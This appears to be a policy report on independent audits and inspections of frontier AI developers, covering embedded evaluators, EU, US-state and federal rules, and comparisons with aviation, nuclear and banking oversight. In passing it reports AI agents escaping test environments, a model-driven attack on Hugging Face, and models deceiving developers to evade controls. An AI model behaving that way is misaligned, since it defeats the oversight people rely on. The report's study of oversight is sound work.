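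The assessors don't have the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. They can't read Slack, where staff talk informally, and OpenAI decides in advance which employees they may have substantive conversations with. To talk to anyone else, they must involve management first, according to an NPR story relayed in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the magazine's criticism.

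Apollo's rule on employee statements could hide problems that an audit should reveal. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that her team routinely skips a safety check, and no document records this. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but can't publish what she said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but an assessor could deal with those in other ways, such as asking a second employee or printing the company's denial alongside the claim.

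Apollo's redaction terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge.

The three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed all see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that it treats auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. She said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The lack of standards explains why the first contracts are cautious, but there were also no standards when Altman made his specific promise.

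### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays?

The labs choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with this privileged access know it "comes at a cost". Anthropic and OpenAI say that evaluators control their own conclusions, and METR's unfavourable review in May supports Anthropic's claim. But a lab can influence a report without censoring it if the evaluator wants to be invited to do the next one.

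As a partial alternative, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk report, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The request would then come from people who own no shares in the company. Anthropic had not used this option for its August report.

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says most of its funding comes from foundations and individuals, along with a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It also says it can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs or at their direction. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a lab's fees. Its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

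The labs give METR free use of their models. In the Hugging Face investigation alone, METR's researchers used about $400,000 worth of credits from OpenAI. METR discloses these gifts, which are of little value to anyone who isn't running tests. But METR studies the most advanced AI and can't do much without access to it, so a lab could hurt it more by withdrawing access than a client could by no longer paying.

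Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest, because a damaging finding about Claude could reduce its sales. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is due to evaluate models, run adversarial tests and check whether models behave as intended, but the details of access and publication are not yet settled. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI that month.

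Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which makes independence and transparency critical. But it would be hard to say that Accenture meets Anthropic's requirement of financial independence, at least without a strict separation between Faculty and the staff who sell Claude. Faculty could still do good technical work, and a big consulting firm can supply staff that a nonprofit can't.

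### Are six people enough?

Six people can't read everything at a company the size of Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that a team that small will spend most of its time keeping up, and that the areas it doesn't reach will go unreviewed. He considers the arrangement a pilot and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for".

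A small team can investigate a few questions well if it chooses them itself and the company's staff help. In the autumn assessment, two Anthropic employees met with METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR thought they were probably the two people who knew most about the subject. Their help saved a great deal of time, but it also meant that METR relied on Anthropic's experts to understand Anthropic's data.

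Evaluators can also use AI to read more. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. With more people or more time on site, they could have checked more of that analysis by hand.

There is a wider shortage of qualified people. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so the team at Anthropic is equal in size to about a quarter of them. If labs required evaluators to work inside only one company at a time, METR could place teams of that size at about four labs, leaving almost nobody to develop new tests or investigate the next incident.

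## Which laws require audits or let regulators inspect a lab?

In early December 2026, no US law in force required a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor, although Illinois will require it from 2028. METR works inside Anthropic because the company agreed to let it in, and no US law would stop Anthropic from asking it to leave. Since August 2026, European officials have been able to demand a lab's documents and test its models without its consent.

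### Publishing, auditing and inspecting

A duty to publish requires a company to describe its own safety work. A duty to be audited requires it to let an outsider check that description against its records. An inspection power lets a public official choose which documents or model access to demand.

In the hypothetical case of the failed weapons test, a duty to publish would produce only a summary written by the company that wanted to release the model. An official with inspection powers could demand the test log the next day, but only if she knew to ask for it.

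| Regime | Duty or power | Start | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Inspection: documents and model access on demand | August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of new models, with exceptions | August 2025 | Evaluators the company picks, then the AI Office | None of its own, but AI Act fines can apply |
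| California SB 53 | Publishing and incident reports | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publishing and incident reports | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publishing, incident reports and an annual audit | 2027 for incident reports, 2028 for audits | An auditor the company hires, then the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
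| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for auditors, with no duty to hire one | 2028 and 2029 | State Government Operations Agency | The auditor loses its designation or registration |
| White House accord | A promise to hire an auditor | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | An auditor the company hires and a board committee | None |
| British and American government testers | Testing by consent | Already under way | Government staff | None |

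### What European officials can demand

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that these duties bind any company that has used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

The AI Office can start by requesting information under Article 91. The request is legally binding and must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can ask for the source code or for access through the company's programming interface, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The act's scientific panel, which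 has 60 members according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, can also prompt an evaluation by issuing a warning.

The Commission can then order a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for breaking the rules or refusing access.

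These powers may not cover the models that have caused the most trouble so far. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so it could argue that the Commission had no right to test it.

### The code's rule on outside evaluators

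The AI Act doesn't require a yearly audit of the company. The closest thing to one is in the code of practice, which gives developers one way to comply with the act. Developers that sign the code agree to test each new frontier model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too.

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception avoids retesting after minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself. A lab that underestimates its new model's risks could therefore skip review by the people most likely to notice the mistake.

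OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office first used its Article 91 power in late August, less than a month after receiving it. Some requests covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the safety requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

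On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that formal investigations could follow.

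Even a regulator with strong powers can find out about a problem late, because it has to know roughly what happened before it can ask for the right records. The Commission isn't publicly known to have evaluated any model under Article 92. Etailment reported that the Commission was still building its own secure testing environments in September.

### California and New York: publish and report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so.

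Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers write these summaries themselves, and the law gives the office no power to test the models.

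The definition of an incident is narrow. Most kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack isn't known to have physically hurt anyone, so a developer would probably have to report a similar attack only if it involved this kind of deception.

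New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but requires a more detailed framework and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

State attorneys general can still use their general powers to subpoena documents when they investigate a company. California's did so before suing OpenAI, but received mostly public material.

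### Illinois: the first audit requirement

Illinois's SB 315 requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The bill passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out who may do the audit, what the auditor may see and what the company must publish.

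An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists, and wouldn't need a state licence. The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the term, so it might not rule out a firm like Accenture, which helps sell Anthropic's products but may own none of its shares.

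Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can make them read the documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. "Materials" clearly covers test logs and records of release decisions, but it may not cover staff interviews or access to the model itself, so a company could refuse both.

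The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. If executives released a model after it failed a test, and their framework required a delay, the auditor should report this. A loosely written framework would leave the auditor with little to criticise.

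Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the act entitles them only to a redacted version if they request the report. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some full reports anyway, because the act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests.

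The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more, so a company could skip its first audit and pay a fine no larger than the auditor's bill. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger reason to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York acts both expressly rule out private lawsuits.

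### California regulates auditors, but requires no audits

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also set procedures for suspending these organizations for misconduct, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

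The statute in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that it doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. A company might still want one, because an audit that meets the agency's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The verification organisations must report to the state each year on their methods and changes in their funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

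AB 1405 will create a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check the AI controls that companies need to comply with state law. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is stricter on conflicts of interest than the Illinois act. It bars audits by anyone with a financial, business, employment or other relationship likely to impair their independence, which would probably exclude a firm that sells the developer's products. Auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job with the company for a year afterwards.

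The auditor's report must describe any gaps in the evidence, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give it only to the company. A developer that received a damning report in 2029 could keep it private unless another law required disclosure.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee will receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

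If companies keep this promise, directors will get information about safety from someone other than the chief executive. That would be an improvement at Meta, which appears to lack such a committee. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company could therefore hire a friendly evaluator, give it a narrow task and claim to have complied.

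Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced a timetable. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Four weeks is little time to choose an auditor, so most companies will probably pick one they already work with. The announced timetable does not require the companies to publish the auditor's findings and sets no penalty for missing a date.

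### Federal testers and the FTC

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In June 2026 Trump ordered the government to set up a system for examining frontier models before their release, but that is also voluntary, so a company can refuse to take part without breaking the law.

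The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The exact scope of the inquiry isn't public, but it could examine whether the labs' public claims about safety match their internal records, since a false claim can be an illegal deceptive practice. The FTC could therefore give a voluntary promise some legal force. For example, a lab that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face a deception case.

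However, the FTC has no general duty to check whether frontier models are safe. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which aims to keep the United States ahead in AI. The two roles may conflict if the inquiry finds something that would slow the companies down.

### A national audit law, and its price

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require audits nationwide. The government would license private organisations to do the audits and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. According to Fathom (2026), which developed this model and campaigns for it, the auditors would judge whether a company had adequately reduced catastrophic risk. That is much harder to judge than whether the company followed its own framework, but more useful to know. Fathom also wants the government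 to be able to make companies fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The draft that preceded the bill, released in June, would have required an audit every six months. It would have given auditors full access to records, staff and systems, which is clearer than Illinois's "materials". Companies could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

In exchange, the bill suspends state laws on building AI models for three years, though Congress had already rejected other versions of this idea. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to override state law through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold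 some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

If a three-year override took effect in early 2027, it could cancel Illinois's audits for 2028 and 2029. The public would be worse off only if the federal audits started later or were weaker. SB 315 partly provides for this, because it would let developers comply through a federal law with equivalent or stricter audits. If Obernolte accepts Trahan's November revision, it would avoid the problem by leaving in force state laws that are more protective. In September, Obernolte hoped for a House vote in December, Saxena reported.

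### Britain's access by consent

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, can't compel a lab to show it anything, but it has had better access than officials with more formal authority. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access, while the UK institute was already testing the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission one of its own models, also voluntarily.

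A lab may be more willing to reveal a weakness to testers who can't fine it, and the institute's technical staff produce findings the lab can use. But the lab decides which models the institute sees and for how long, and it could end the relationship after an embarrassing result. The Commission can now insist on access, though it will still need skilled testers and some cooperation from the lab's engineers to learn much.

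### Should audits be mandatory now?

According to a California Assembly analysis of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told legislators in 2025 that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that running the state's scheme for auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. Those sums could matter to a small company or a state agency but are trivial for a frontier developer.

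The lack of standards is a better objection. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. Two honest auditors could examine the same lab and disagree, and the lab could hire the more lenient one the next year. A clean report might also give directors and the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. A deadline that forces every lab to hire an auditor at once could take the best people away from evaluating models.

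The case for a legal duty is largely that companies have dropped or fallen short of their voluntary promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards when it judged that competitors would continue anyway. OpenAI's assessors have less access than Sam Altman promised in September. Both companies gave reasons, some of them sensible, but each decided for itself whether its reasons were good enough, and both can do so again under the White House accord.

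A requirement that starts in 2028 and covers only the largest developers seems a reasonable compromise. Auditors don't need a mature science of AI safety to find out whether a company followed its framework, who saw a failed test and who approved the release. They can wait until standards improve to judge whether the framework is good enough. Before the audits begin, Illinois could make them more useful by giving the attorney general the right to read the unredacted reports.

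## What do aviation, nuclear power and finance show about these checks?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire and pay their own auditors. Listed companies have done this for decades, and so have polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where an experiment showed that the arrangement can fail badly. Nuclear plants and large banks have government inspectors they didn't choose, while Boeing's own employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. AI developers differ from all of these companies, but the older industries have had time to learn which checks fail.

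### Reporting a danger at a nuclear plant or an airline

The United States encourages people to report problems in several quite different ways.

| Scheme | Who can use it | What the reporter gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear worker protection | Staff of plant operators and their contractors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Helps only after the retaliation |
| Aviation worker protection | Staff of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Only 90 days to complain |
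| NASA's aviation reporting system | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | Confidentiality, and usually no penalty for an honest mistake | Nobody has to act on a report |
| Securities regulator's awards | Anyone with original information about a breach of securities law | A share of the money the regulator collects | Pays only after a successful case |

The nuclear and aviation laws mainly protect reports of legal violations. At a nuclear plant, the operating licence makes most safety procedures legally binding, so an engineer who reports a colleague for skipping a required test is reporting a violation. A frontier AI developer needs no licence in the United States and wrote most of its safety procedures itself, so a similar law would leave out many dangers at an AI lab, far more than it does at a nuclear plant.

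The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also punish an operator for retaliating, whether or not the worker sues. In 1996 an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut appeared on the cover of *Time* after years of complaints about how the plant handled its spent fuel. That autumn the NRC ordered the operator to hire an outside group to monitor its treatment of workers who raised concerns. The NRC treated workers' fear of speaking up as a safety defect, and this was part of the reason that the two reactors that eventually restarted had stood idle for more than two years. This cost the company far more than a lawsuit would have. No American regulator has the power to keep an AI model switched off because staff are afraid to raise concerns.

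NASA's reporting system for pilots exists because one airline didn't share a warning with others. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their instructions for landing near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which couldn't punish them, began receiving the reports instead.

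NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except for crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days and has a clean recent record. A pilot is therefore less likely to be penalized if she reports her mistake than if she hides it. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

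But NASA can do no more than pass on what it learns. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, a captain reported through the system that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX until the second crash four months later.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, leaving out cases that looked frivolous. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each alleged fraud. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower.

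Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed only 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 per cent. Dyck and colleagues explain these differences partly by the effort needed to detect fraud. An employee may come across it during normal work, while an outside investigator has to search for it.

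Employees also often faced retaliation for speaking up. In 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Among cases with a named employee, 82 per cent involved a claim that the company had fired her, forced her out or significantly changed her job.

Rewards seem to have overcome some of this reluctance. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive between 15 and 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Such rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries, though they couldn't assign rewards at random. They found no sign that the new protection for employees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act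 of 2002 had any effect, but this evidence is weaker because their data ended only two years after the act passed.

The study covers alleged frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many others stayed hidden or who might have found them. It also concerns money, which leaves records that a court can examine. But it gives a good reason to doubt that a right to sue after dismissal is enough to make people speak up.

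### Would cash awards work at a lab?

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. In the 2025 financial year it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The total had been about $600 million in 2023, and it rose to more than $158 million for 65 people in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). An employee deciding whether to risk her career can't count on a payment. One whistleblower whose help saved the SEC significant staff time received nothing because the agency hadn't collected any money.

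Awards also attract junk tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in 2025. Because a larger fine brings a larger award, an employee could also profit by waiting while the damage grows. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025.

An award scheme for AI would need larger fines than American states now impose. At the SEC's rates, California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 would bring an award of at most $300,000, far less than the shares Daniel Kokotajlo reportedly risked when he left OpenAI. A 10 per cent award on a €600 million fine under the EU's AI Act would be €60 million, but the act doesn't offer awards. A fixed payment for reporting a serious danger early might suit AI better, because it wouldn't depend on a disaster or a huge fine.

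### Enron's auditor and the overseer that followed

When a company hires and pays its own auditor, the auditor can lose business by being honest. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who didn't, and found no significant evidence that they gained other clients as a result.

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron while selling it advice, so its auditors had to judge work the firm had helped design. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. In early 2001 Andersen removed one of its accounting experts from Enron matters after he objected to Enron's methods and Enron complained. Enron was bankrupt by the end of the year. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its employees had shredded Enron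 documents, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC supervises. The PCAOB registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. The act also made a committee of the audited company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and stopped auditors from selling many kinds of advice to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require this.

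Auditors exposed 6 per cent of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample before the Enron-era reforms and 24 per cent afterwards. The increase may reflect a new auditing standard that made auditors more responsible for detecting fraud, although the scandals may also have made auditors more alert.

The PCAOB hasn't made audits reliable. Its inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. KPMG, one of the biggest firms, also obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to examine, and its staff improved the paperwork in advance. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI developer that learned in advance which records an auditor would sample could improve those records in the same way.

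Sarbanes-Oxley made auditors answer to a regulator as well as to the client, but the client's board still chooses the auditor and the client pays. Researchers in India tested what happens if a regulator also changes who chooses and pays the auditor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report.

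Plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules.

| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
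| Payment | From the plant, about 24,000 rupees ($510) on average | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees ($960) |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Experts repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

Under the ordinary rules, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29 per cent of readings. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and their auditors reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

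The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator sometimes closed the worst polluters or cut off their electricity, so owners had reason to fear an honest audit.

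The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the trial can't show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or higher pay mattered most. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get much less of the benefit. The trial also shows that qualifications, limits on how long an auditor may serve one client and the threat of losing certification weren't enough. Some of the American rules for AI auditors rely heavily on similar safeguards.

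The researchers also tested sending government inspectors more often. Their fuller account of the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results. Plants in the test group received 3.1 inspections a year instead of 1.4, and more than twice as many official notices for violations, but they didn't receive significantly more costly penalties. The estimated effect on pollution was about half that of the new audit rules and wasn't statistically significant, so the extra inspections may have had no effect. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment was too many steps away from the inspection to change much.

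### Inspectors on site

The NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. The operator must give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. An inspector can't stay at one plant for more than seven years, which limits how close she becomes to the people she inspects. If she finds a serious danger, the NRC can order the plant to shut down. METR's team at Anthropic has similar access but can't order the company to do anything.

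Large banks have had government examiners working inside them for decades, and Anthropic has compared METR's role to theirs. Examiners read internal records, question managers and can require changes. Even large teams of examiners have sometimes missed serious risks. In 2012 one federal agency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost roughly $6 billion on trades in London. They hadn't recognised the danger in time, partly because the bank had told them little about the trading.

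Nuclear operators and banks pay for most of this supervision through compulsory fees. Company funding need not compromise supervision if the company can't choose its inspector or stop paying. Banks have occasionally been able to choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which moved it to a different federal agency that depended on fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

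### Boeing's employees as government representatives

The FAA has long let private engineers approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything. From 2009 Boeing chose the employees who did this work, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues.

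In an internal survey, 39 per cent of these employees said they had felt undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. A congressional committee later found that several of them knew about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when new software wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. None of those who knew told the FAA. The software contributed to both crashes that led to the lawsuit against Boeing's directors.

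These employees resembled the tester in the invented AI case, except that they were supposed to represent the government. That role didn't protect them from the managers who controlled their careers. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve each appointment, limited what Boeing could certify for itself and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

More rules still didn't ensure good manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. The head of the FAA told senators that his agency had relied too much on checking paperwork and too little on inspection. An AI auditor who read only release checklists could miss a similar failure, such as a monitoring system that somebody had switched off.

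### When supervisors see the problem and wait

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. Supervisors from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had watched the bank closely for years.

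Supervisors had noticed much of what was wrong. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks. In summer 2022 supervisors lowered their rating of its management and began preparing a formal agreement requiring improvements, but they hadn't finished it when the bank failed about seven months later. The review blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also found that supervisors had underestimated the danger and hadn't forced the bank to fix problems quickly enough. The private auditor, again KPMG, had approved the bank's accounts two weeks before the failure.

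Nuclear inspectors have also been too slow. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until February after the operator objected. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce the operator's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision.

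Supervisors at the bank and the plant had enough access and legal power to act sooner, but they lacked a firm deadline or were unwilling to order a costly halt while the danger was still uncertain. Officials overseeing AI would face the same difficulty if a developer disputed a test result for a model worth billions of dollars.

### What carries over to AI developers

A nuclear inspector can compare the plant with its licence, and a bank examiner can compare the bank's capital with a legal minimum. An AI inspector would often have no such standard. Nobody can yet measure reliably how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or say how much help is too much. Reactors also run for decades with few major changes, while a lab may release several models in a year. Airlines can learn from millions of flights, but AI developers have had few serious accidents to study.

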